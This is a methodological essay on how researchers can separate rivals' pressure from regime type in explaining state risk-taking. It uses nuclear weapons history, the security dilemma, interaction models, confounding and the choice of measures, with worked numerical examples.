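# Research Designs for Separating International Pressure from Regime Type in State Risk-Taking

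## Two explanations for why states take dangerous risks

Governments sometimes knowingly risk disaster. They rush a weapon into production, skip safety tests, or threaten a war that they might then have to fight. Political scientists usually explain such choices in one of two ways. The first is that rivals abroad leave the government little choice, and almost any government in its place would do the same. The second is that the risk comes from how the country is ruled, above all from nobody at home being able to stop the leader. Scholars of war and nuclear weapons have long debated these explanations, and the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence has given the debate new importance. It is hard to settle because the two causes tend to occur together.

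### A decision that fits both explanations

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, Joseph Stalin signed an edict of the State Defense Committee, the small Soviet wartime cabinet that he chaired. The edict created a Special Committee of nine men under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, to supervise everything from uranium mining to the production of a bomb. The committee had to take any recommendation that needed a government decision directly to Stalin. No organisation or individual could interfere in the work or ask for information about it without special permission. Beria also received control of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. The programme was dangerous because plants built in a hurry could expose their workers to radiation, and because the United States, the only country with the bomb, might strike before the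 Soviet Union had its own.

The first explanation fits this decision well. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, quotes a request that Stalin reportedly made that month to the physicist Igor Kurchatov and the munitions commissar Boris Vannikov. He asked for the weapon as fast as possible because "the balance has been destroyed" and a bomb would remove a great danger. Sagan likens the request to a "textbook example of realist logic", in which a state responds to a threat. The quotation is weak evidence of what Stalin thought, because it goes back to a 1970 Soviet magazine article and because a leader can cite national security as the reason for almost anything.

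The second explanation also fits, because no parliament, court or party committee could refuse Stalin the money or the men, and his edict barred outsiders from finding out how he was using them.

The timing seems to favour the threat as an explanation. In an earlier decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), the same committee had told the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Stalin's rule was much the same in 1942 as in 1945, so it cannot alone explain why the programme sped up when it did. But Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, and the end of the war freed people and factories. The timing also doesn't show whether a Soviet government that answered to a parliament would have moved as fast or taken more care.

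Risk-taking means choosing an option with a known chance of serious harm, whatever the outcome. South Africa's government built six atomic weapons in the 1980s. Sagan recounts that it reportedly planned to reveal them if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country directly and, if necessary, to drop one or more into the ocean as a test, in the hope of shocking the United States into intervening. The occasion never arose, and South Africa destroyed the weapons in 1991. A researcher who counted only disasters would record no risk-taking in this case. Such a count would also distort comparisons between regimes, because a dictatorship can hide an accident more easily than a government that faces a free press.

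### The systemic account

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the best-known version of the first explanation, sorted theories of war in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) by which of three "images" they treat as the main cause. The first image is human behaviour, the second is the internal structure of states, and the third is international anarchy. Anarchy here means that no authority above the states holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Waltz regarded the third image as "the framework of state action", but he also held that explaining international outcomes requires looking at the characteristics of states as well as their situations.

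Waltz made the case for the third image most directly in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989). Tribes, principalities, empires and nations have all fought wars, under very different economic systems and ideologies. Waltz argues that if the supposed causes vary so much while war keeps recurring, part of the cause must be something all these groups share, which is the need to provide for their own security. He compares states with firms. An economist can say a good deal about how firms will respond to a competitive market without studying how each one is managed. The more competition limits what a state can do and still survive, the more predictable its behaviour becomes. Systemic pressure is the push to act that a state feels from rivals and the distribution of power abroad, whoever governs it.

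Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how this pressure can arise even between states that only want to be left alone. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together, unless one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. In the equivalent choice about arms, each state ranks the outcomes from best to worst as both holding back, arming alone, both arming, and holding back alone.

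A little algebra shows what follows. Let R be the value of mutual restraint, A the value of arming alone, B the value when both arm, and E the value of being exploited, and let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice only if

pR + (1 − p)E ≥ pA + (1 − p)B,

which requires p to be at least (B − E) / [(R − A) + (B − E)].

If R, A, B and E have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 0, the state should hold back if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will too. If being exploited would mean conquest, so that E falls to −8, the threshold rises to 91%. A state could then prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, be 90% sure that its rival will hold back, and still arm.

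This is why pressure differs between states under the same anarchy. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which was protected by the sea and could wait until an enemy had shown its intentions, with Austria, which was surrounded by strong powers and could not. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about the danger of falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates replied that if the Soviets got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". President Truman approved the work in January 1950, so a democracy whose advisers disagreed openly rushed to develop the weapon for reasons close to those that Stalin reportedly gave. The Second World War is a broader example. On the realist reading that Sagan sets out, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and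 Japan all began atomic programmes because each feared that the others had done so or soon would.

Waltz is more careful than some who use his argument. He does not claim to explain particular wars, and he leaves the question of how different governments respond to outside pressure to theories of foreign policy. He also argues that pressure can discourage risk-taking, because once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, the prospect of losing even a city or two made their leaders cautious. He admits that anarchy cannot explain why both kept adding weapons long after each could survive an attack and retaliate, and he looks for the causes inside the two countries. The override claim, that strong systemic pressure makes different regimes take similar risks, therefore applies his reasoning to individual decisions more confidently than he does.

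### The regime account

The inequality above has no term for who governs, but the values in it depend on who is deciding, and a ruler's may differ from the country's. A ruler may stay in power after a war that ruins the population, or be killed after a humiliating retreat that does the population no harm. The estimate of p also depends on who is deciding. Jervis himself says that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they face.

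Regime type is the form of rule in a country, above all how far institutions can restrain or remove its leader. It can affect risk-taking through accountability, veto players and selection. Accountability gives a leader who expects to lose office after a failure a personal reason to avoid gambles whose losses would fall on the public. Veto players are the people or bodies whose consent a policy needs. A legislature that must approve the budget, or a regulator that must license a reactor, can delay or stop a project even if the leader does not fear losing office. Selection works earlier, by determining who becomes leader. Where plots and purges are the only way to gain power, leaders will tend to be people who have taken risks that most others would refuse.

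Dictatorships also differ from one another. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader to account for foreign policy. The insiders' preferences also matter, because civilians tend to be more sceptical of military force than the officers who form the core of a junta. Under personalist rule, one leader controls offices, security forces and policy without effective checks, so neither civilian nor military insiders can hold that leader to account. Weeks's types are bosses and strongmen, juntas, and "machines" run by political elites.

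Weeks's later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), combines data from many countries with cases that include Stalin's Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the Argentine junta of the Falklands War. She found that different kinds of dictatorship behave differently in conflicts, which is a real difficulty for the view that a dictatorship's internal politics can be ignored. Her evidence concerns war, however, and a ruler who is quick to attack a neighbour may not be quick to skip safety precautions in a laboratory. Whether personalist rulers are also more likely to seek nuclear weapons is a separate question.

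In its strongest form, the regime account compares two countries with the same rival, geography and technology. One leader must persuade a cabinet and a legislature and may lose the next election, while the other doesn't need to persuade anyone. If the second leader takes more risks, the gap is the regime effect, which is the difference in risk-taking that regime type makes when systemic pressure is the same. Waltz's framework allows for this effect. He writes that theories about the inside of states explain why "different units behave differently despite their similar placement in a system".

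Some domestic causes are not effects of regime type, though. Sagan contrasts the security explanation of nuclear weapons with a "domestic politics model", in which officials, scientists or politicians promote a bomb for their own purposes. Such people exist in democracies too, so evidence that a laboratory lobbied for a weapon does not show that another form of government would have refused it.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate them

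A study could correctly find that personalist rulers take more risks than other leaders even if the difference comes from the threats their states face rather than from personalist rule. Suppose there are 200 states, 100 under heavy threat and 100 safe. Personalist rulers govern 80 of the threatened states and 20 of the safe ones. Half of the threatened states and a tenth of the safe ones take a dangerous risk, regardless of who governs them. This means 42 of the 100 personalist states take the risk, compared with 18 of the 100 other states. Personalist rule appears to more than double risk-taking, although it has no effect in this example.

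The threat in this example is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. A country with a hostile army on its border has reason to concentrate power in one office, silence critics and give soldiers a larger part in government. The same army also gives it reason to take risks. The German invasion of 1941 led to the creation of the State Defense Committee, although Stalin had already ruled without effective checks for years.

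Comparing threatened states only with one another would expose the error in the example, since half of each group takes the risk. Real cases are harder because some regimes make their own enemies. If a ruler seizes land or threatens his neighbours, they will soon arm and ally against him. If he then builds a dangerous weapon, he is responding to real pressure that his own rule helped to create.

Historians have disagreed over this question in the Soviet case. According to Waltz, most Americans blamed the Cold War on Soviet society and government, while revisionist historians blamed the United States. He rejects both views and argues that two great powers in a world without a third were bound to fear each other. The edict is consistent with both the common American view and Waltz's. If the common American view was right, some of the pressure Stalin faced in August 1945 was a reaction to Stalin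 himself, whereas if Waltz was right, a different Soviet government would have faced most of it anyway.

Scholars of nuclear weapons disagree over the same problem. Sagan concludes that each explanation fits some past cases well and others badly. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several historical cases, partly in reply to Sagan. It accepts that domestic politics and norms play a significant role but finds that security concerns influence both. If so, a case in which domestic politics looks decisive may still have begun with a threat.

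Domestic constraint on leaders also varies more than a label such as "democracy" suggests. In their review essay *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, Hyde and Saunders (2020) propose that every government has a default level of constraint, set by its institutions and generally higher in democracies, which leaders can raise or lower to some extent. A president can ask the legislature for a vote that he does not strictly need, or keep a programme secret from most legislators. Hyde and Saunders still consider regime type crucial, because democracies and autocracies differ in how easily, how often and at what risk they can make these changes. Their essay offers a framework for interpreting existing findings and does not measure how often leaders do this. But if a democratic leader responds to a frightening rival by bypassing the legislature, and then takes the same gamble as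 a dictator, pressure has produced the similarity partly by weakening domestic constraint. A researcher who codes the country as a democracy throughout will miss this effect.

The two explanations favour different policies. If systemic pressure is the main cause, the best way to reduce dangerous risks is through agreements between rivals, with enough verification that each can safely hold back. Replacing a reckless leader would then help little, because his successor would face the same rival. If regime type is the main cause, reform should focus on domestic institutions, such as legislatures that can see secret programmes, regulators that can halt them, and limits on what one person can order. An agreement would do less good where no one at home can make the leader keep it. The two remedies can also interfere with each other. Sagan warned that policies designed for one proliferation problem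 could worsen others, and expected severe tension between American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons and efforts to strengthen the norm against having them.

To find out which explanation matters more, researchers follow one state as its leaders or the threats it faces change, compare many states or pairs of states, study how governments respond to a rival's surprise breakthrough, and read the records of individual decisions.

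## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

The claim that foreign pressure matters more than regime type can mean several things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. A researcher therefore has to word the claim precisely before choosing a method. The wording also affects which facts about a country to hold constant, because threats can change a country's regime and can also result from it.

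### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim is that pressure has an effect, meaning that governments of the same kind take more risks when they face a greater threat. To test it, a researcher compares similar governments under different threats, or one government before and after a threat appears. To test the claim that regime type has an effect, the researcher compares different kinds of government under the same threat. Both claims can be true. Hiroshima may have made Stalin hurry, and he may also have accepted dangers to his workers that a government answerable to a parliament would have refused.

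The claim that pressure has a larger effect than regime type is bolder. To test it, researchers have to decide how large a change in threat to compare with how large a change in regime, and the two have no natural common unit. An invasion, for example, is a much larger change in threat than one more missile test by a rival. The answer also depends on which states are in the study. If they all face severe threats, threat cannot explain any difference between them, even if it leads every one of them to take the risk.

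The override claim is that differences in behavior between regimes shrink as international pressure rises. Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, attributes this view to neorealism, the school of thought that grew out of Waltz's work. Neorealists expect that international pressures will in general "override domestic interests, internal political struggles, and the characteristics of particular states". Testing this requires comparing democracies and dictatorships under both low and high threat, which makes four groups. If a study covers only governments in grave danger and finds that democracies and dictatorships behave alike, it can't show whether pressure made them alike or whether they already were.

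### The interaction model

One equation can express all four claims:

risk = a + b(threat) + c(regime) + d(threat × regime)

In the model Risk = a + b(Threat) + c(Regime) + d(Threat × Regime), Risk is the percentage of governments that take a particular gamble. Threat is 0 when low and 1 when high. Regime is 0 for a government that institutions can restrain and 1 for a personalist one. The risk for a constrained government under low threat is a, and high threat adds b to it. The gap between the two regimes at low threat is c, which is often mistaken for the effect of regime in general. High threat changes that gap by d, so the gap at high threat is c + d.

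If personalist governments take more risks than other governments in calm times, so that c is positive, the override claim requires d to be negative. In its strictest form, the claim requires the gap to disappear under high threat, so that c + d equals zero. The invented figures below show how much this differs from the claim that pressure has the larger effect.

| | Constrained governments | Personalist governments | Gap | Ratio |
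|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| High threat | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 |

Here a is 2, b is 18, c is 4 and d is 0. High threat adds 18 points for either kind of government, while personalist rule adds 4. Pressure is clearly the larger cause, but the gap between regimes is the same at both levels of threat, so the override claim is false when effects are measured in percentage points.

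The claim that pressure weakens the regime effect holds if the researcher uses ratios. Personalist governments are three times as likely as constrained ones to take the risk at low threat, but only 1.2 times as likely at high threat. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The ratio of the odds also falls, from about 3.1 to 1.3. Two researchers who fit different models to this table could therefore reach different conclusions about whether pressure weakens the regime effect.

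Ratios also depend on whether the researcher counts the governments that gamble or those that refrain. The share that refrain is 98% against 94% at low threat and 80% against 76% at high threat, so the ratio between the shares rises slightly, from 1.04 to 1.05.

The scale should depend on the research question. Someone who wants to prevent disasters will care about percentage points, because personalist rule adds four dangerous choices per hundred governments in crises and calm times alike. A ratio suits a theory in which causes multiply each other's effects. If personalist rule tripled whatever risk the situation created, 60% of personalist governments would take the gamble under high threat, but the table shows 24%. Either scale is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

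Small samples make the override claim look better supported than it is. With 100 governments in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points for the high-threat gap, nearly three times the gap itself, and about 13 points for the change in the gap. Such a study would often find no statistically significant difference between regimes under high threat, even though one exists. The world has only about 200 states, and observing each for many years adds less information than the number of observations suggests, because a state's behaviour in one year resembles its behaviour the year before.

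### Versions of the override claim

The gap between personalist and constrained governments can also close because nearly all of them take the risk. If 97% of constrained governments build a weapon under high threat, the rate for personalist governments can be at most 3 percentage points higher. The similarity may then reflect a crude measure of risk-taking, since governments that all build the weapon may still differ in how many safety tests they skip.

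In another version, pressure closes the gap by weakening the constraints on democratic leaders, as when a leader bypasses the legislature before a gamble. The regime effect then seems to shrink if a researcher classifies countries by their constitutions, but it may be as large as ever if the researcher measures how constrained the leader was on the day of the decision, because the regimes have become more alike. The distinction matters for policy because protecting the legislature's powers in a crisis would reduce risk if lost constraint caused the gamble, but would do little if a fully constrained leader would have gambled too.

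Researchers also need to specify whether they expect pressure to increase or reduce risk-taking, since it can encourage caution, as Waltz argued about nuclear-armed superpowers. It is also not always clear which states are under pressure. Elman points out that Waltz gives two accounts of small states. In one, they have little margin for error, so they must pay close attention to the outside world. In the other, great powers take less interest in them, which leaves more room for domestic politics.

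Elman uses the early American wars to argue that the rules of a presidential democracy affected both when the United States fought and how. In 1812 Britain had an army of about 300,000, and the Americans had hastily assembled some 11,000 troops. A weak state that responded to the balance of power should have stayed on the defensive, but the United States declared war. The troop numbers overstate the imbalance, though, because Britain was also fighting Napoleon. A defender of the override claim could therefore say that international pressure on the United States was weak in 1812.

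That reply is reasonable only if the defender had a way to measure pressure beforehand. Elman makes a similar complaint about Stephen Walt, who argued that vulnerable states often have to side, reluctantly, with the power that threatens them. If a weak state sides with the threatening power, Walt can point to its exposed position, and if it resists, he can say that it preferred to resist all along, so neither action would count against his theory.

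### When threat and regime influence each other

The table compares governments under the same threat, but governments are not spread evenly across threats. Suppose that 80% of personalist governments and only 20% of constrained ones face high threat. The overall rate for personalist governments is then

0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 6% = 20.4%,

and the rate for constrained governments is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

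The raw gap is 14.8 points, but the gap at either level of threat is only 4 points. Whether the other 10.8 points are spurious depends on why personalist governments face more threats.

One possibility is a threat-first diagram, with an arrow from threat to regime and arrows from both to risk. This makes threat a confounder, as in the earlier example of the 200 states. Controlling for it means comparing governments that face the same level of threat and averaging the comparisons, which gives the correct answer of 4 points. The remaining 10.8 points would have been there whoever governed.

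In a regime-first diagram, the arrow runs from regime to threat. Personalist rulers quarrel with their neighbours, so 80% of them face high threat, when only 20% would have done so under constrained rule. The figures stay the same, but now all 14.8 points are an effect of personalist rule. Four come directly from how the ruler decides, and 10.8 come from the enemies he makes. A researcher who controls for threat will report only the 4 points and omit the other 10.8.

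Threat is then a post-treatment variable, meaning that the supposed cause changes it. Controlling for it distorts the estimate of the cause's total effect. The regime effect, defined as the difference between regimes under equal pressure, is narrower than the total effect and is still 4 points in this example. A researcher who wants only that figure might think it safe to control for threat in either diagram.

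Controlling for threat can mislead, because something else may influence both threat and risk-taking. Suppose half of all governments, whatever their type, have a reckless officer corps, which provokes the neighbours and raises the chance of a dangerous gamble from 5% to 25%. Personalist rulers always provoke the neighbours too, but neither personalist rule nor threat has any effect on the gamble. Overall, 15% of each kind of government takes it. Among threatened governments, however, all the constrained ones have reckless officers, since nothing else would have brought them under threat, while only half of the personalist ones do. The rate of gambling is therefore 25% for threatened constrained governments and 15% for threatened personalist ones, so controlling for threat makes personalist rule look safer when it makes no difference.

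The same problem affects estimates of pressure. In the threat-first diagram, threat affects regime, so controlling for regime removes the part of threat's effect that comes from bringing personalist rulers to power. If the two kinds of government are equally common in the example, 23.2% of all threatened governments take the risk and 2.8% of unthreatened ones do, a difference of 20.4 points. Controlling for regime reduces the difference to 18 points. A single regression therefore cannot estimate the total effects of both causes, and comparing its two coefficients does not show which cause matters more.

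Researchers can partly solve this problem by checking when a threat arose. It is usually right to control for a threat that existed before a regime came to power, because the regime cannot have caused it, but a later threat may be partly the regime's doing. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks had to make such choices when they studied which rulers sought nuclear weapons. Geography is an even safer control because rulers rarely choose their neighbours, but it changes too slowly to explain why a government took a risk in one year and not in another. Any measure of threat will also contain errors, so controlling for it will leave some confounding.

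### Evidence that threats shape regimes

The idea that foreign danger produces strong rulers is old. *The second image reversed* (Gourevitch 1978), named after Waltz's second image, treats the internal structure of states as a possible result of international politics. Gourevitch compares war to a market that rewards some forms of organisation and punishes others. Because of the English Channel, England needed a navy rather than a large standing army, and the navy was of little use for repression at home. Prussia lay on a flat plain with rivers that an army could easily cross. In the seventeenth century its ruler, the Great Elector, persuaded the representative assemblies (the Estates) to give him a standing army with its own funding, which they would not supervise.

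Gourevitch also gives the best counterexample. Poland was about as exposed as Prussia and had a similar place in the world economy, but it developed the *liberum veto*, which let a single member block the business of parliament. Its neighbours eventually partitioned it. Threat therefore pushes states towards certain regimes without determining which one they get. Researchers need such exceptions, because if every threatened state became a dictatorship, there would be no threatened democracies for comparison. Poland's fate also suggests that the historical record is biased, since threatened states that failed to centralise were less likely to survive long enough to appear in later data sets.

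Much of the statistical work on this question concerns the democratic peace, the finding that democracies very rarely fight each other. In *Democracy and peace*, Thompson (1996) argues that the link between democracy and peace may be at least partly spurious. Earlier settlements about which state would dominate their region helped early democracies emerge and last. These democracies did not compete fully for regional dominance or territory, so they had less reason to attack anyone.

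Gibler (2012), in *The Territorial Peace*, describes a fuller mechanism. When a neighbour threatens to take land, ordinary people fear occupation and look to their leader for protection. The state recruits more soldiers, opposition parties find it harder to object, and over time the checks on the executive weaken. Gibler's example is Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have disputed since 1947. He sees Pakistan's army-backed regimes as the typical result and India's democracy as a rare exception. He accepts that regime type may affect how quickly states respond to threats, but holds that territorial conflict controls their foreign policy. This position is close to the override claim.

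Gibler and Braithwaite (2012), in *Dangerous Neighbours, Regional Territorial Conflict and the Democratic Peace*, come closer to testing that claim. They mapped clusters of territorial disputes between 1960 and 1998 to identify unstable neighbourhoods, then examined whether two democracies were less likely than other pairs of states to have a fatal dispute. Once they took the clusters into account, shared democracy was a significant predictor only in more peaceful neighbourhoods, and in their interaction model the effect of regime also applied mostly there. The override claim predicts this pattern. But the study concerns conflict between democracies, which may treat each other gently for reasons unrelated to how either would handle a dangerous weapons programme. The regimes themselves may also have caused some of their neighbourhoods' instability.

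Park and Colaresi challenged Gibler's wider argument by re-examining his earlier work on stable borders. They reported that shared democracy still made conflict less likely after they controlled for borders. Gibler replies in *Contiguous States, Stable Borders and the Peace between Democracies* that their result about borders concerns states that are not neighbours, whereas his argument concerns neighbours. When he repeated the analysis for neighbouring states, using several measures of stable borders, shared democracy was no longer a statistically significant predictor of conflict. Even if he is right, the result may not extend to rivals such as the United States and China, which share no land border.

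A more direct test is whether countries become less democratic as war approaches. Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, began with 261 cases of a country fighting in a war between 1816 and 1992. They kept those in which the country fought a neighbour or a major power and lost at least 1,000 people in battle. After they dropped cases with too little data and merged overlapping wars, 113 remained. For each case, they tracked the country's score on a 21-point democracy scale for up to 20 years before and after the war, and looked for a shift in the last few years of peace that the existing trend did not explain.

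With a three-year window, democracy scores fell significantly in 10 of the 113 cases, rose in 16, and showed no significant shift in the other 87. There were 9 significant falls with a one-year window and 12 with a five-year window. Even these counts may overstate how often a coming war reduced democracy. One of the largest falls was in Egypt before the Sinai War of 1956, but army officers had already overthrown the monarchy in 1952, for reasons that went well beyond a coming war.

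This is good evidence against a sudden turn to autocracy on the eve of war, but weaker evidence against Gibler's theory, in which threats act over decades. Gibler objects that war is usually the last stage of a long process, and that a state may have centralised power well before the fighting starts. He prefers earlier signs of danger, such as territorial claims and a neighbour's military build-up. The democracy score is also too coarse to detect some changes that matter for risk-taking. Mousseau and Shi note that Britain postponed elections during the Second World War and that the United States interned citizens of Japanese descent, yet neither country's score changed.

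Gibler and Tir (2010), who support the theory, concede in *Settled Borders and Regime Type* that research on external threats as a cause of regime type had generally failed to find systematic evidence. They suspect that earlier studies mistook the absence of fighting for trust and cooperation. They instead studied peaceful transfers of territory between states, and argue that these settlements can lead to democratic transitions. But a leader who gives up a territorial claim may already be planning to loosen his control at home, in which case the settlement would be an early sign of the transition and only partly its cause.

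### Evidence that regimes create threats

If democracies have safer borders because they settle disputes better, the regime-first diagram is correct and Gibler's order is wrong. Gibler and Owsiak (2018) tested this in *Democracy and the settlement of international borders, 1919 to 2001* and found little evidence that democracies were more likely than other regimes to settle their borders. Two neighbours were rarely both democracies before they reached their first border agreement or fully settled the border. Democracy is therefore unlikely to explain most peaceful borders.

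Borders are only one source of threat, however. A ruler can also make enemies by invading a neighbour, supporting rebels abroad or starting a secret weapons programme, and a study of border agreements would not capture any of these. Threat and domestic politics may also influence each other. Gibler describes a theory by John Vasquez in which territorial conflict brings hard-liners to power and their policies then make war more likely. Such a government faces both danger it inherited and danger it created.

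Elman's American case has a similar sequence without the vicious circle. In the 1780s British statesmen would not negotiate seriously with Congress because it could not enforce a commercial treaty. That weakness and foreign threats helped produce the Constitution of 1787, whose institutions then affected how the country responded to later threats. A researcher who controlled for regime type would therefore leave out one of the ways foreign danger influenced American behaviour, while ignoring foreign danger would overstate the Constitution's effect.

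The evidence for the threat-first diagram is stronger over decades than over the few years before a war. The regime-first diagram remains plausible for individual rulers who provoke their neighbours. Researchers should therefore specify when they measure each cause and which effect they are estimating.

### A checklist for a testable claim

A claim about pressure and regime type needs the six elements in this table. The example is an override claim about unsafe weapons.

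| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The leader with the final say over a nuclear weapons programme. The government counts as personalist if no one at home could dismiss the leader or block the programme when he took office. |
| Choice | Putting a weapon into service before finishing the safety tests that the programme's own engineers required. |
| Comparison | Personalist against constrained governments under high threat, and the same comparison under low threat. Threat means a rival's territorial claims and military build-up in the five years before the leader took office. |
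| Scale | Percentage points, chosen before the analysis. |
| Time span | The leader's first five years in office. |
| Refuting result | The gap is at least as wide under high threat as under low threat, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a fall of half or more. |

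## Choosing measures of threat, regime and risk

Researchers can't observe threat or regime type directly, so they rely on proxies such as a shared border or a democracy score. A proxy may be noisy or may partly measure one of the other variables. Either problem can lead researchers to find a regime effect that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Threat

The checklist defined threat as a rival's territorial claims and military build-up. Researchers can also use the measures in this table.

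| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Can the regime change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared land borders | How easily an enemy could attack over land | Distant enemies; also treats friendly neighbours as threats | Rarely, mainly through conquest or union |
| Rivalry lists | Long hostility between two particular states | New enemies, and changes in danger from year to year | Yes, by starting or ending a quarrel |
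| Past militarised disputes | Threats and uses of force that took place | Dangers that never led to a clash | Yes, by provoking disputes |
| Relative capabilities | Whether a rival is strong enough to win | Whether the rival wants to fight | Yes, slowly, through spending and conscription |
| Leaders' own estimates | The danger as the leader saw it | Dangers that the leader overlooked or kept off paper | Yes, by rewarding or punishing what advisers report |

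Counts of past disputes need particular care because they can include the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. If a reckless ruler threatens his neighbours six times in ten years, his state will appear heavily threatened, and the count is then a post-treatment variable. Counting only disputes that another state started reduces the problem, though a neighbour may have acted first because it expected an attack.

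The usual measure of relative capabilities is the capability ratio, which is one state's share of two states' combined military and industrial resources. In the replication data for *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Kenkel and Carroll report that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. They used machine learning to build a better substitute, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. But even a good forecast of who would win a dispute doesn't show how likely the dispute is to occur.

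Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) estimated that likelihood to study military spending in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*. Their working paper, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, covers 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They first estimated the probability that each pair of countries would have a fatal dispute, then combined these probabilities into a yearly figure for each country. If a state has a 5% chance of such a dispute with one neighbour, 2% with another and 1% with a third, and the chances are independent, its overall probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 7.8%.

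This measure is a poor choice for separating threat from regime type, because the model behind it includes democracy as a predictor of conflict. If a country became a dictatorship, its estimated threat could rise even if its neighbours had done nothing. A researcher could avoid this by re-estimating the probabilities without the regime variables.

*Forecasting military expenditure* started from the same model. Past spending, institutions and economic conditions improved the forecasts more than the security variables did. Threats may still matter a lot, because last year's budget already reflects last year's threats.

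It is safer to measure threat from evidence about the rival than from leaders' own estimates, and to treat a leader's misjudgement as something that regime type may explain. Leaders' estimates are relevant if, as Jervis says, leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, but the quality of the estimates may depend on the regime. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) describes the CIA's Office of National Estimates, where Sherman Kent's insistence on disinterested analysis gave the staff some independence from Washington politics. Intelligence officers who serve a personalist ruler may have no such protection, and may write what he wants to read. If he then gambles because he overestimates the danger, his form of rule has contributed to the gamble.

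### Regime type

The Polity data set scores countries from −10 to 10 by combining how leaders come to power, how far others can constrain them, and how openly citizens can compete for influence. Only the constraints on leaders closely match what this debate means by regime type, and two countries can have the same total with different levels of constraint. The total also separates democracies from dictatorships better than it separates dictatorships from one another. Polity's separate seven-point score for constraints on the executive is usually the better choice for a study of risk-taking.

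Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to rate specific features, such as whether the legislature can investigate the executive. It combines their ratings statistically and publishes a margin of uncertainty with each score, which helps researchers correct for measurement error. Ratings of a country as a whole can still miss what happens in a secret programme. In 1944, for example, the United States had a strong legislature, but very few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was building.

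Indices of personalist rule, including the eight-question index that Way and Weeks used, directly measure features such as who controls appointments and the security forces. They capture differences between dictatorships that a democracy scale can miss, but they don't measure how constraints on leaders vary among democracies. The coding can also be circular. If a historian decides that nobody could restrain Saddam Hussein because nobody stopped him from invading Kuwait, the invasion becomes evidence of both personalist rule and risk-taking. Coders can avoid this by relying on appointments, dismissals and purges that took place before the decision.

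A leader can change all these regime scores by closing a parliament or purging the army, and a foreign threat may give him an excuse to do so. Researchers should therefore say whether a score dates from before the threat or from the day of the decision.

### Risk-taking

The most visible sign of risk-taking is a government starting a hazardous programme, such as one to build nuclear or biological weapons. This measure captures a large and deliberate commitment, but not how carefully the government carries it out. A government may also decide against a programme simply because it lacks the money or the scientists. Regime type can affect both whether a government starts a programme and when the programme becomes known, since a dictatorship may hide one for longer than a democracy could.

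Counting skipped safety steps comes closer to the definition of risk-taking, because engineers usually require a step to prevent a known harm. This measure would also suit AI developers that set themselves tests before a release. But the count depends on how many steps the rules require. A government that requires 40 tests and skips four has a worse record than one that requires five and skips none, even though it has carried out 36 tests and the other only five. A government can also improve its record by deleting a requirement. Researchers should therefore judge every programme against the same outside list of tests, although they can do so only where detailed records survive.

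Hindsight can distort either measure. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, observed that leaders later regretted most of the decisions scholars had cited as risky. A scholar might study Kennedy's part in the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed, but not his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis.

O'Neill also warns against inferring a leader's attitude to risk from a risky choice. A cautious leader will choose a dangerous option if the safe one looks bad enough, so Stalin's rush to build a bomb doesn't prove that he liked to gamble. When outcomes are sums of money, economists can define a risk-neutral person as someone who is indifferent between $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Most foreign policy decisions have no equivalent standard, because losing a war or an ally has no agreed monetary value.

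O'Neill's solution is to compare decision makers with each other. If two leaders face the same choice between a safe option and a gamble, the one who demands a higher chance of success before gambling is more risk-averse. This method suits research on the regime effect, which also compares governments in the same position.

### Bueno de Mesquita's risk score

In *The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that leaders start wars only when they expect to gain from them. He added attitudes to risk to the theory in *The War Trap Revisited* (1985). He proposed measuring those attitudes from states' alliances, which let him calculate a score for every state in every year, across centuries, without reading records of decisions.

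The calculation begins with how much each other state could expect to gain by challenging the state in question. That depends on the challenger's chance of success and on how similar the two states' alliances are, which serves as a sign of how far their policies agree. Adding up these expected gains gives a total, V, and a higher V means that the state is more exposed. A simulation then tries out other sets of alliances to find the lowest and highest totals that the state could have had that year. The risk score is

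R = (2V − V_max − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

R runs from −1 for a state with the safest possible alliances to 1 for a state with the most dangerous ones. If V can range from 2 to 10 and is 4, R is (8 − 12) / 8 = −0.5, which counts as cautious. The reasoning is that a state that stayed exposed when it could have been safer must have accepted the danger for the sake of something else.

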